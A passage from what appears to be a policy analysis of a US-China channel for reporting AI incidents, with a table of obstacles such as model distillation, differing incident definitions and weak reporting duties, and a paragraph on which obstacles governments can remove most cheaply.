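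| Distillation | Makes companies reluctant to share details | Serious, because copying would continue |
| Different risks and negotiators | Can block it until both define an incident and name technical staff | Can block it for the same reasons |
| Doubts about promises | Can block it if companies need not report | Blocks a long agreement |
| Leaders' opposition | Small | Blocks it for now |

The two obstacles that can stop communication through the channel are also those the governments can remove with the least sacrifice. Each government can define an incident, appoint someone to answer the telephone, and make its own companies report incidents without giving up chips or delaying a model. The reporting duty needs the most work, because Washington's arrangement with developers is voluntary and China's main rules don't cover models that companies use only internally.
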